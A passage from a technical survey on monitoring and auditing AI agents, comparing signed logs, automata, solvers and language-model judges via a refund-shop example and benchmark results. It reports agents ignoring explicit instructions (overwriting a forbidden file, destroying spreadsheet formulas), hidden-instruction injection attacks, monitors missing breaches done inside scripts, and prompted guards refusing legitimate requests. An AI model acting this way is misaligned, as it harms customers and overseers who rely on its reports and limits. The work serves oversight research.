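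Signatures have a similar weakness. The provider signs the log with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But a provider that holds the private key can alter the log and sign the new version. Signing an old log also proves nothing about what happened to it before it was signed, as *Auditable Agents* notes.

### Signed checkpoints

Hua and colleagues deal with this problem by giving the customer evidence while the session is still running. Their recorder calculates a hash chain

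h<sub>n</sub> = H(h<sub>n−1</sub> ‖ H(T<sub>n</sub>))

where T<sub>n</sub> is the nth record, H the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The starting value h<sub>0</sub> is the hash of a fixed label and the session's identifier. After every record, the recorder signs the session's identifier, the number n and h<sub>n</sub>, and sends this checkpoint to the customer's software. The software accepts it only if the signature is valid, n has gone up by one and the new hash extends the previous one. If the shop later changes any record that the checkpoint covers, its log no longer reproduces the customer's hash.

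A call is recorded only after it finishes, so a dishonest provider could run a call and leave it unsigned. To prevent this, the recorder signs an announcement of the tool and its arguments before each call, and runs the call only after the customer's software has stored the announcement. For customers who keep no checkpoints, it also periodically publishes hashes on a blockchain.

In a live test, an agent wrote a file outside its permitted folder, and the provider deleted the record before publishing the final hash. The verifier found no violation when it lacked the customer's checkpoint, but ruled against the provider when it had the checkpoint. In this system, that ruling triggers a payout. The test ran each case only once, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how well it would withstand determined attackers.

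Recording and publishing the hashes takes under 20 milliseconds per tool call, or under 80 with signed checkpoints. Blockchain fees cost less than one US cent per session. In OpenClaw, signed checkpoints add 49 milliseconds to a call, about 1.3% of the 3.8 seconds the agent needs per call on average, including the model's own work. Bindschaedler and colleagues report only 48 microseconds per event, but they measured local processing. The recorder built by Hua and colleagues also sends its records to a separate store and waits for the customer's software.

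These measures protect existing records but do not show that every action was recorded. Zhao and colleagues describe another case, in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. They also cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over a harness's own log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. The refund shop could compare its log with the payment company's statement, checking each for entries missing from the other. A single refund missing from a complete approval log proves a breach of P1. Proving that the agent kept P1 all month is much harder, because the shop has to rule out any unrecorded refund.

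### How many breaches the records reveal

Hua and colleagues also measured how many breaches fixed rules can detect from such records. They used three benchmarks, or sets of test tasks for agents. AgentDojo gives agents office, banking and travel tasks, with hidden instructions meant to make the agents send money or data to an attacker. In τ³-bench, agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. ClawsBench has 60 tasks in simulated workplace services. The researchers ran two models, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the first two benchmarks and OpenClaw with GLM-5.2 on the third.

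They first applied their rules to the records each benchmark already produced. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, they then changed the harness to record more in structured form. In τ³-bench, for example, they gave the agent a tool for requesting the customer's permission, and the tool stored the customer's answer with the exact call it covered.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a breach | Detected from existing records | Detected from structured records | False alarms, existing → structured |
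|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 251 (94.4%) | carried over | 7 of 97, carried over |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 161 | 148 (91.9%) | carried over | 9 of 97, carried over |
| τ³-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 | 20 (16.3%) | 77 (62.6%) | 0 → 0 of 41 |
| τ³-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 | 29 (19.2%) | 87 (57.6%) | 1 → 1 of 12 |
| ClawsBench, GLM-5.2 | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) | 3 → 5 of 51 |
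| Total | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 20 (6.7%) → 22 (7.4%) of 298 |

The totals depend heavily on AgentDojo, which supplies 427 of the 709 runs with a breach. Its harness did not change, so its figures are the same in both totals. On the other two benchmarks together, detection rose from 52 of 282 runs (18%) to 167 (59%), a much larger improvement than in the totals, from a much lower starting point. AgentDojo also suits fixed rules unusually well, because the rules there compare recipients with a list of permitted ones, and a successful attack usually sends something to an outsider.

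Most of the improvement on τ³-bench came from recording approvals. Rules that read the customer's approval of the exact call detected a breach in 136 runs. In 81 of the runs with breaches that the rules still missed, detection would have required interpreting the text to tell whether something the agent told the customer came from the customer, a tool, or neither. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also changed three sentences of the policy to explain the new tools and labelled breaches against the changed version.

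For AgentDojo, a run is labelled a breach if the attack succeeded according to the benchmark's own test. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, three language models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) labelled every run independently, and the majority decided. Two people then labelled 30 runs from each of these two benchmarks and settled their disagreements. The models' majority matched them on 27 of 30 runs for τ³-bench and 24 of 30 for ClawsBench, but the models identified only one of the five breaches the people found in the ClawsBench sample. The 37.5% for ClawsBench therefore means very little, because it depends on these labels and on only eight runs with a breach.

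A run counts as detected if the rules flag at least one breach in it, even if they miss others or flag the wrong one. In 44 of the 49 runs detected on τ³-bench with the existing records, the flagged rule matched one that the models had marked.

Fifteen of the 22 false alarms arose because the user had named a recipient only in free text. Some of the other seven may be real breaches. For example, a ClawsBench rule that limits identical requests to three flagged an agent that reread a document several times around a single edit. The two people classified this as a breach, although the models did not.

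About 70% of the runs in this experiment contained a breach. In the earlier example, only 2% of the 1,000 sessions contained one, so the same detection and false-alarm rates would give about 16 correct alerts and 73 false ones. The shop would need a second check before acting on any of them.

### Privacy limits

Detailed records also accumulate personal data. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that full logs can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in EU data protection law (GDPR) that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need, but it does not work out a solution. This is a problem for a shop that has published P4, because copying whole customer files into a log uses the data for more than the customer's request.

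The simplest remedy is to record only the data needed to check the rules. Checking P2 requires the amount of each refund but not the customer's name or address. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access by role and keeping only the evidence that an investigation requires.

A system can erase data without breaking the hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers hashes of the contents, while the encrypted contents are stored in separate columns. After the retention period, the system clears those columns and adds a record of the erasure to the chain. An auditor can still verify that a decision took place and how it turned out. But if the refund amount was among the erased contents, nobody can check P2 for that refund again, so the shop has to run its checks before the data is erased.

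Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each record's contents with a separate key, so an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can read the contents of only those three. The keys in each batch derive from a single batch key, and anyone who obtains it, for instance through a court order, can read the whole batch. Permanently erasing a record therefore also requires destroying or replacing the batch key. Tool names and times stay readable throughout. They write that whether this kind of erasure satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps the data and whether someone could link the remaining details to a person.

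## Checking the record against fixed rules

A temporal formula describes a whole trace, but a checker running alongside the agent receives one event at a time. It has to store whatever matters from earlier events, such as a supervisor's approval of order 17, and can discard the rest. The usual method is to turn the formula into a finite automaton.

### From formula to automaton

An automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and event. It starts in one state and moves once per event. Some states are acceptable places to stop. Standard algorithms can turn any formula of temporal logic on finite traces into an automaton that stops in an acceptable state exactly when the trace satisfies the formula.

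For P1 (approval before every refund), the automaton for an order x needs three states:

- "waiting", where it starts. An approval of x leads to "approved", and a refund of x leads to "broken".
- "approved", which no later event changes.
- "broken", which no later event changes either.

P3 (a confirmation of every refund before the close) also needs three:

- "clear", where it starts. A refund of x leads to "owed".
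- "owed". A confirmation of x leads back to "clear", and the close leads to "broken".
- "broken", which no later event changes.

The checker runs one copy of each automaton per order. For order 18, the example trace gives these states and verdicts:

| Event | P1 state | P1 verdict | P3 state | P3 verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | waiting | pending | clear | pending |
| 1. approve order 17 | waiting | pending | clear | pending |
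| 2. refund order 17 ($60) | waiting | pending | clear | pending |
| 3. refund order 18 ($40) | broken | broken | owed | pending |
| 4. confirm order 17 | broken | broken | owed | pending |
| 5. close | broken | broken | broken | broken |

No event leads out of "broken", so P1 would stay broken even if an approval arrived a minute after the second refund. The copies for order 17 end in "approved" and "clear", so the agent kept both promises for that order.

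If this session had crashed after the fourth event, the trace would contain no close, and the P3 automaton would have stopped in "owed". Since "owed" is not an acceptable final state, a checker that tests the final state would still report a breach, but one that reports a breach only when the automaton reaches "broken" would miss it.

ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues that checks tool calls against temporal formulas, works on this principle with a few refinements. A fixed set of states cannot represent a running total of refunds, which could take any number of values, so ContrAgent keeps totals in counters outside the automaton. The automaton receives only the result of a check, such as whether the total is still within the limit. ContrAgent stores the part of the formula that the agent still has to satisfy and simplifies it after each event, rather than building the automaton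 in advance, so the work per event does not grow with the length of the trace. The simplification never reports a breach that did not happen, but it can report one a few events after it became unavoidable.

The same checker can block calls or audit stored traces. When ContrAgent blocks a call, it reports the missing step to the agent and removes the attempt from the trace it monitors, so the shop has to log the attempt separately. For a promise like P3, it reminds the agent of unfinished obligations when the session is about to end, and declares a breach only after that reminder.

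### Tracking commitments against a clock

The automata above count events and ignore the time between them. Researchers on multi-agent systems had built monitors that use a clock long before language-model agents existed. Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, used a logic that Kowalski and Sergot had devised for reasoning about events and their effects. Its basic unit is the fluent, a statement that is true during some periods and false during others, such as "the light is on". Events start and end fluents, and a fluent F holds at time t if

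some event started F at a time s before t, and no event ended F between s and t.

Chesani and colleagues turn "this commitment is in this state" into a fluent, so events move a commitment through its life cycle. A conditional commitment, such as "if the customer pays, the seller will deliver", becomes active when an event creates it. If the condition comes true, an unconditional commitment replaces it. If the deadline for the condition passes first, the commitment expires and the debtor owes nothing. An active unconditional commitment can end in three ways:

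- satisfied, when the promised result comes about in time;
- violated, when the deadline passes without it;
- cancelled, when someone, usually the debtor, withdraws it.

Someone can also release the debtor, or transfer the commitment to a new debtor or creditor. Other models treat cancellation as a form of violation. Distinguishing the two helps an audit, because a cancellation is an act that appears in the record, whereas a violation is something that did not happen.

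Suppose P3 required a confirmation within ten minutes of the refund, and the agent refunded order 18 at 14:02:11. The refund creates an active commitment with a deadline of 14:12:11. A confirmation at 14:09 satisfies it. If none has arrived by the deadline, the commitment is violated, even if the session is still open. Without a deadline, a commitment can be satisfied but never violated during the run. In the original P3, the close of the session serves as the deadline.

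Some promises require a condition to hold throughout a period, such as a rental car working for the whole rental. The agency violates this promise as soon as the car breaks down, but can satisfy it only once the rental ends. The car-rental contract in the paper also contains amounts that nobody knows in advance. If the agency takes more than two days to replace a broken car, it owes the customer $20 for each further day, so the monitor has to compute the debt when the replacement arrives.

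*Commitment Tracking via the Reactive Event Calculus*, an earlier paper by the same group, describes the monitor's answers as provably sound and irrevocable. But Chesani and colleagues wrote in 2012 that commitments had not yet appeared in practical applications.

The state of a commitment also depends on whose record the monitor uses. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a merchant must ship goods within five time units of payment. The shipper notifies only the customer. If the notice arrives late, the customer can infer a violation, but the merchant can't because it never receives the notice. Tosca solves this by adding messages that forward the missing information.

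In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a commitment counts as discharged only after the party that delegated the work has verified the evidence.

### Locating the breach with a solver

VIGIL, which enforces the written instructions in agent skills, uses a solver instead of an automaton. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. VIGIL uses it to check whether the recorded facts are compatible with a given rule.

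For P1, the facts from the example trace include:

- event 1 approves order 17;
- event 2 refunds order 17;
- event 3 refunds order 18;
- event 1 comes before event 2, and event 2 before event 3.

VIGIL expands the rule into one condition per event: if this event refunds order x, some earlier event approved order x. The condition for event 2 is true because event 1 approved the same order. The condition for event 3 requires an earlier approval of order 18, but the facts contain none. The facts therefore contradict the rule, which means the agent broke it.

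The solver can also return a minimal set of conditions that produces the contradiction. Here that set contains only the condition for event 3, so VIGIL reports event 3 as the breach. When VIGIL runs alongside the agent, it blocks that call before the money leaves.

If the agent had made two unapproved refunds, either condition alone would contradict the facts, so a minimal set would contain only one of them. Finding one is enough to block the first bad refund, but an auditor who wants to count every breach in a stored trace would have to remove that condition and run the query again.

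VIGIL treats the record as complete, so it would also report a breach of P1 if the approval had been given but the shop had lost the log entry for it.

The facts fix every value in this setting, so the solver has little to work out, and an ordinary loop over the events would reach the same verdict on P1. The solver is convenient because one procedure evaluates any rule in VIGIL's language and locates the failure. The language also covers cases beyond P1 to P3. One form of rule requires a response within a set number of events. Another applies only to the final version of a result, so an agent that produces a faulty spreadsheet and then replaces it with a correct one has not broken the rule.

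### Checks of a single call

Simpler systems decide on each call as the agent proposes it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule language with three main parts: a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For P2, the trigger would be a proposed refund, the check would be "amount above $100" and the enforcement would be "stop". A rule can instead ask the user, run another action or have the model reconsider. In the paper's example, an agent must ask the user before transferring money to someone outside the user's family.

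*Progent* (2025) presents a system that allows or forbids individual tool calls. A language model can draft these permissions for each request and update them while the agent works. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that hostile text in a tool's result could cause such an update to loosen the permissions, and that the guarantees otherwise depend on error-prone, hand-written policies.

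A check of a single call, like a Cedar policy, can decide P2 by itself but needs stored approvals to decide P1. Xiao and colleagues constructed four traces that each break a rule, for example by issuing a refund without a prior policy check or making a third transfer where the rule allowed two. Every call in these traces also occurs in some trace that follows the rules, so a check without memory cannot detect any of the four breaches.

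AgentSpec's checks call small programs that the developer writes, and one of these could look up order 18 in the shop's approval database. That would be enough to detect the breach of P1. The agent breached P3 by not sending a message, so detecting that breach would require a separate check triggered when the session closes.

Wang and colleagues report that, in their own tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and every hazardous action by simulated household robots. Most of those hazards lie in a single action, such as a destructive command, so the results are little evidence of how well AgentSpec handles breaches that span several steps.

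### VIGIL against single-call checks and a judge

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL in June 2026 on 152 labelled runs, 72 of which broke a rule. Some came from SkillsBench, a collection of recorded runs by agents using skills. For the others, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to replay tasks from Skill-Inject, which have malicious instructions hidden in skill files. They compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, Progent and Claude Opus 4.6, which acted as a judge and received the whole trace and the skill's instructions.

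| System | Breaches detected (of 72) | Recall | False alarms (of 80) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 95.8% | 8 | 89.6% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 47.2% | 12 | 73.9% |
| Progent | 40 | 55.6% | 47 | 46.0% |
| Judge | 48 | 66.7% | 5 | 90.6% |

AgentSpec and Progent missed about half of the breaches because many of them depended on an earlier step or on which file that step had produced. Progent also flagged more than half of the harmless runs because its lists of permitted calls left out many legitimate commands. The judge raised the fewest false alarms but missed 24 breaches, even though it had the full trace.

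Part of the gap between VIGIL and the single-call systems comes from the test's design. Where a policy depended on history, Li and colleagues gave AgentSpec and Progent the closest rule that a single call could support, and deliberately added no memory. AgentSpec might do better if a developer connected it to stored approvals. On two other benchmarks, where one action is usually enough to identify the breach, the differences are small. AgentSpec's recall was 96.7% on AgentDojo, compared with 99.3% for VIGIL, and 93.1% on SafeAgentBench, a set of household-robot tasks, compared with 94.4% for VIGIL.

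The 95.8% probably also overstates how well VIGIL would do on unselected runs. The researchers labelled a run as a breach only if they could identify both the broken rule and the responsible events from the trace, and discarded unclear cases. Breaches that leave little evidence are therefore rare in the sample. In one such breach, which VIGIL missed, a script called secure_archive.py wrote an unencrypted archive and deleted the source file without the required integrity check in between. Both actions took place inside the script, so the trace did not show them.

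Detailed records mattered more than any other part of the system that Li and colleagues tested. When they hid the arguments of each call from VIGIL, the record showed that the agent had run a command but not on which file. Recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9% and precision from 89.6% to 78.0%.

VIGIL's 10% false-alarm rate would be a burden in normal operation. If 20 of 1,000 refund sessions contained breaches, VIGIL would produce about 19 correct alerts and 98 false ones at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

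### VIGIL on published skills

Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 agent runs that used skills published by companies and open-source developers. They replaced external command-line programs with stand-ins that only logged the calls, so no mistake could do real damage. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them, a precision of 77%. Recall is unknown because they report no comparable review of the runs without an alert.

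Some of the confirmed cases stem from defects in the instructions, such as NVIDIA's missing limit on retries and Cloudflare's example that contradicted its own rule on secrets. In others, the instructions were clear and the agent ignored them:

- With a spreadsheet skill from Anthropic, the agent opened a workbook in a mode that loads only the computed values and then saved it. The skill warned against this because it destroys the formulas.
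- With a Microsoft skill for writing documentation, the agent overwrote an existing instruction file, although the skill told it never to do so.
- With the Databricks skills, the agent continued after a failed version check.

Only cases like these three are clearly broken promises. For the Trail of Bits fuzzing skills, the researchers derived the rule from a warning in another tool's documentation. Li and colleagues do not give the number of confirmed cases in each group, so it is unclear how many of the 34 were broken promises. The study does show that agents sometimes disregard explicit instructions even when nobody is attacking them.

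### ContrAgent in customer service

Xiao and colleagues published their results for ContrAgent in September 2026. Their main live test used SOPBench, in which agents handle requests in seven areas, including banking, hotels and health care, under written operating procedures that permit some requests and forbid others. "Success" is the share of permitted requests that the agent completes, and "safety" is the share of forbidden ones that end without the forbidden action. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each area.

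| Condition | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard, no procedure in the prompt | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse many legitimate requests, and the language-model guard blocked even more of them. The prompted agent completed 87% of permitted requests when the procedure had one or two constraints, but only 18% when it had ten or more. ContrAgent's success was at least 77% and its safety at least 92% for procedures of any length.

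When the researchers switched to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success rate still fell from 90% to 68%, because a checker that stops wrong actions can't make a weak model finish the task.

These conditions favour fixed rules. SOPBench provides each procedure as a structured tree of conditions, and the researchers compiled their rules from that tree. A company whose promises exist only as prose has to translate them into rules first, which introduces errors. The language-model guard was also a weak baseline. The judge that Li and colleagues used, a stronger model given the whole trace, flagged only 6% of harmless runs.

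The results were weaker on stored SOPBench traces, where Xiao and colleagues applied the same rules to runs by 23 models. The false-alarm rate was below 1% for 19 of the models and highest, at 4.5%, for Llama 3.1 8B. Recall was only 75.1% across 5,435 unsafe traces, and 54.7% on 95 unsafe traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test. The missed breaches came mainly from gaps in the rules. Correcting the most influential piece of recorded information, whether the final action had succeeded, raised recall by only 0.3 percentage points.

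For an auditor who works from logs, these figures are more relevant than the 98% from live blocking. In the example of 1,000 refund sessions with 20 breaches, a recall of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would give about 15 correct alerts and 10 false ones. VIGIL's rates would miss four fewer breaches but produce a far less manageable list. The tests are too different to rank the two systems, but one plausible reason for ContrAgent's lower false-alarm rate is that people had inspected its rules beforehand, whereas VIGIL writes new rules for each run.

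### Risky records and injected instructions

R-Judge is a set of 571 records of agents at work, 301 of them unsafe, covering ten types of risk. With rules based on the benchmark's description of those risks, ContrAgent reached a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 87.0%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o as a judge and about 89% for people. AgentAuditor, which gives a Gemini 2 judge a memory of earlier cases, scored higher than ContrAgent. Xiao and colleagues attribute ContrAgent's misses to records in which the harm lay in the meaning of a text rather than in the sequence of calls.

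They also replayed AgentDojo's hidden-instruction attacks. Their rule blocks an action if its target (such as a bank account) first appeared in a tool's output, the user never mentioned it, and the task does not require it. This reduced the share of successful attacks across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. The researchers took the list of legitimate targets from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real shop would not have. A variant that learned from the recorded attacks reduced the share to 1.7%, but they tested it on those same attacks.

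Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others achieved their aim through its written reply. If the shop promised that its agent would never give customers false information, a checker that reads only tool calls would also miss false statements in the agent's replies.

### Successful runs that broke the procedure

Benchmarks often grade an agent by the final state of a database. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service in retail, air travel and telecommunications, Xiao and colleagues also checked whether the agent had followed the written policy along the way. They applied 37 rules to 4,464 recorded runs. In the following table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of tasks that a model completed correctly in all four attempts. The second is the percentage it completed correctly all four times without breaking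 a rule.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6 → 0 | 36.0 → 0 | 25.4 → 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 → 46.5 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 19.3 → 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6 → 13.2 | 26.0 → 14.0 | 17.5 → 2.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.6 → 41.2 | 38.0 → 30.0 | 26.3 → 12.3 |

The zeros for Claude 3.7 come almost entirely from breaches of one rule, which few customers would care about. All three policies forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 did so in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. Without that rule, its second figures rise to 59%, 26% and 19%.

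Other breaches are more serious. In 46% of its successful telecom runs, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage, although the policy required the lookup first. The customer still got the right result, so a test of outcomes alone would have passed all of these runs. A correct result is therefore no evidence that the agent kept a promise about procedure, such as P1.

### Who ran the tests, and on which models

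Two of the three ContrAgent authors list an affiliation with Sponsio Labs, a company whose open-source monitoring software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so they have an interest in the outcome. Li and colleagues likewise evaluated their own system, and they adapted the competing systems themselves.

The models in the SOPBench and τ²-bench tests are also old for work published in September 2026. None is newer than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A checker gives the same verdict on the same trace whatever model produced it, but newer models may break rules less often or in different ways. In the stored SOPBench traces, GPT-5 has 14 unsafe runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 417. If breaches become rarer, precision will fall even if the false-alarm rate stays the same. A current model without a guard would probably also score higher than 32% on safety.

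### Running times

On a laptop, ContrAgent's median time to check a call ranged from 0.10 milliseconds on SOPBench, with 38 to 65 rules loaded, to 0.59 milliseconds on τ²-bench, with 43 rules. On τ²-bench, 99% of checks took 1.4 milliseconds or less. Wang and colleagues also report millisecond delays for AgentSpec.

VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per trace on a server. A language model took 4.05 seconds of that to translate the policy, the solver took 0.27 seconds, and extracting the facts took 0.06 seconds. The total hardly grew with the length of the trace, because the model receives only a list of the actions, argument names and values in the trace, and that list soon stops growing. If an operator stores the translated rules, each check takes about a third of a second. With stored rules, running VIGIL before each call in a 50-call session would add roughly 17 seconds, compared with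 less than a tenth of a second for ContrAgent. Even without checks, the session would take over three minutes at the 3.8 seconds per call that Hua and colleagues measured for OpenClaw.

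## Using a language model to judge a breach

Suppose the shop adds a sixth promise, P6, that the agent never misleads a customer. A customer asks when the refund on order 17 will arrive. The agent queries the payment system, which returns "5 to 10 working days", but tells the customer the money will arrive tomorrow. A checker that reads only tool calls would miss the misleading reply. A rule that flags the word "tomorrow" would catch it, but would miss "within a day" and wrongly flag a message saying the office is closed tomorrow.

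P6 depends on what a message means, so the shop needs a judge. A rule that requires a customer's consent also needs one when customers answer in their own words. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) gives the example of recognising replies that amount to a "yes". P4 (customer data only for that customer's request) also depends on meaning, but a judge isn't enough because there is no record of how the agent used the data.

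### One judgement, step by step

"Never misleads" is too vague to apply consistently, so the shop first writes a rubric that tells the judge what counts as a breach. For P6, the shop could define a message as misleading if it contradicts a tool result the agent had already received, unless the agent corrects the error before the close. The shop should decide on that exception itself, or the judge may allow it in one session and not in the next.

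The judge then receives the promise, the rubric and the trace, with every event numbered. The trace has to include the agent's messages and the full tool results, since the judge can't tell that "tomorrow" was wrong without the payment system's response. The question to the judge should be narrow, for example whether any message about order 17 contradicts an earlier tool result.

The judge should support its answer with quotations. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a guard model returns the clause it flags as broken, the evidence and a comparison of the two, and a fixed program checks that the quoted text appears in the input. This catches invented quotations but not real ones that don't show a breach. The same model therefore reviews each suspected breach and rejects it if, for instance, the instruction was optional or the evidence shows that the agent followed the rule.

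Here the verdict is "broken". If the query had failed and the trace contained no delivery time, the right verdict would be "undecidable". The shop has to give the judge "undecidable" as an option, because a judge that can only answer yes or no would have to guess in such a case.

Some judges also give a confidence level with each verdict. A level of 90% is informative only if people agree with about nine in ten of the verdicts that carry it, which the shop can test by reviewing a sample. The shop can then send doubtful cases to a person. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* when they used a model to label their data.

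### Asking about many rules

A company may have hundreds of rules, and how it presents them to the judge affects the result. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) compared several methods on a benchmark of recorded web-agent runs in six environments, including a shopping site and GitLab. The unsafe runs came from two attacks, one that plants false examples in the agent's memory and one that manipulates web pages. People reviewed every label. The following figures are averages over the two attacks.

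| Method | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Broken rules found | Queries to GPT-4o | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question about the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 s |
| One question per rule | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 s |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 s |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 s |

"Broken rules found" is a stricter measure than recall, because a method can flag the right run but name the wrong rule. With the whole policy in one prompt, GPT-4o named less than a third of the broken rules. Asking about each rule separately more than doubled that share, but it also more than doubled the false alarms. The increase in false alarms is plausible, since one wrong "yes" is enough to flag a run and each additional rule adds another chance of one.

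GuardAgent, an earlier system, uses one agent to guard another. ShieldAgent reduces both kinds of error by giving the language model a smaller task. GPT-4o translates the policy into temporal formulas in advance, and the system groups them by action. When the agent acts, ShieldAgent retrieves only the formulas for that action. Models then establish the facts, such as whether an approval exists, and a program checks the formulas against those facts.

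ShieldAgent doesn't treat every rule as absolute. Each rule r has a weight θ<sub>r</sub>, and the probability of a situation is proportional to

exp(sum of θ<sub>r</sub> over all rules that the situation satisfies).

The system compares the situation in which the agent acts with the one in which it doesn't, and allows the action if

P(act) − P(don't act) ≥ ε,

where the operator chooses the threshold ε. Take P1 (approval before every refund) with a weight of 2, ε = 0 and no approval for order 18. Paying the refund breaks the rule and withholding it satisfies the rule, so the difference is (e⁰ − e²)/(e⁰ + e²) = −0.76 and ShieldAgent blocks the refund.

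If another rule, with a weight of 3, requires refunds for damaged goods and order 18 arrived damaged, the difference becomes (e³ − e²)/(e³ + e²) = 0.46, and the unapproved refund goes through. Such weights reduce false alarms from badly extracted rules but are unsuitable for a public promise, because one rule can outweigh another without the customer knowing. ShieldAgent also lists each rule an action violates, and an auditor should use that list rather than the overall safety verdict.

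Chen and colleagues also ran ShieldAgent alongside a working agent and gave that agent ShieldAgent's feedback. Among the GitLab tasks the agent completed, the share that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half still broke a rule.

### Rules from the agent's own instructions

AgentPex, the system by Sharma and colleagues, takes its rules from the instructions the agent received. For one airline agent, it extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of steps. It also predicts the tool calls that the customer's request should require. Judges then score the trace from 0 to 100 on each group of rules. The judging prompt tells the model to make a checklist, find the relevant passages, compare them with the rules, sort violations into three grades of severity and count them. The final score is

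S = min(lowest score in a critical group, weighted average of all scores),

so good results elsewhere cannot hide a serious failure.

The researchers applied AgentPex to 424 traces from τ²-bench. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and GPT-5 mini was the judge. Of 58 Claude traces with a perfect outcome, 48 contained at least one procedural violation. The most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which happened 449 times across 128 of the 140 Claude traces. A checker can detect that from the message's structure. A judge is more useful for breaches such as subjective comments, which the policy forbade. In one case, the agent told a customer that her new itinerary "now makes more sense".

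Sharma and colleagues manually checked 13 violations that AgentPex had reported and found all 13 correct. If one report in ten were false, a random sample of 13 would still contain no false report about a quarter of the time. They did not measure recall against a set of known breaches, and they checked only two traces that AgentPex had passed, too few to estimate how many breaches it misses.

A threshold of 65 on the reply scores flagged 48% of the tasks that the benchmark recorded as failed. This figure isn't the recall for breaches, because an agent can fail a task without breaking a rule or complete it after breaking several.

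An auditor should also be careful when counting AgentPex's reports, because two judges may penalise the same act. This can happen when the rule against writing and calling a tool at the same time ends up in two groups.

### Judges that learn from labelled cases

Labelled examples can also make a judge more accurate. In *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a model describes each recorded run by its scenario, risk and behaviour. A program then groups similar runs and picks a typical one from each group, with a target of about a tenth of the collection. The model receives the correct labels for these runs and writes an explanation of each. To judge a new run, AgentAuditor finds the eight most similar examples, narrows them to three and shows those to the judge with their explanations.

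The researchers removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. They used R-Judge, a set of risky agent records also used to test ContrAgent, with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the judge. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the accuracy, recall and F1 they report.

| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 82.6% | 20% |
| Told to reason step by step | 89.6% | 35% |
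| Three random examples with explanations | 92.7% | 28% |
| Three similar examples with explanations | 96.3% | 4% |

With reasoning alone, the judge found more unsafe runs but gave too much weight to unlikely risks. Giving it similar examples corrected this. The full system was 96.1% accurate, compared with an average of 95.7% for individual human annotators.

That result is weaker evidence of how well AgentAuditor would work for the refund shop. AgentAuditor learned from labels in the same collection as its test cases, and the shop would have to label its own cases. AgentAuditor also judges whether a run is safe, not whether it kept a promise. An unapproved $40 refund to a customer who deserved it looks harmless but breaks P1. Wen and colleagues found that safety filters such as LlamaGuard often classified runs as safe even when they clearly broke a policy.

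Wen and colleagues trained PolicyGuard-4B, a small model based on Qwen3-4B, to detect policy violations. They started with 733 runs by a web agent. GPT-4o proposed two or three rules for each run, such as not clicking "Delete" without prior confirmation, and people filtered the proposals. Another model, gpt-oss-120B, then labelled which runs broke which rules, imitating a set of human labels. The benchmark has 59,997 pairs of a rule and a run, and 42.4% of them are violations. They trained PolicyGuard-4B on part of it.

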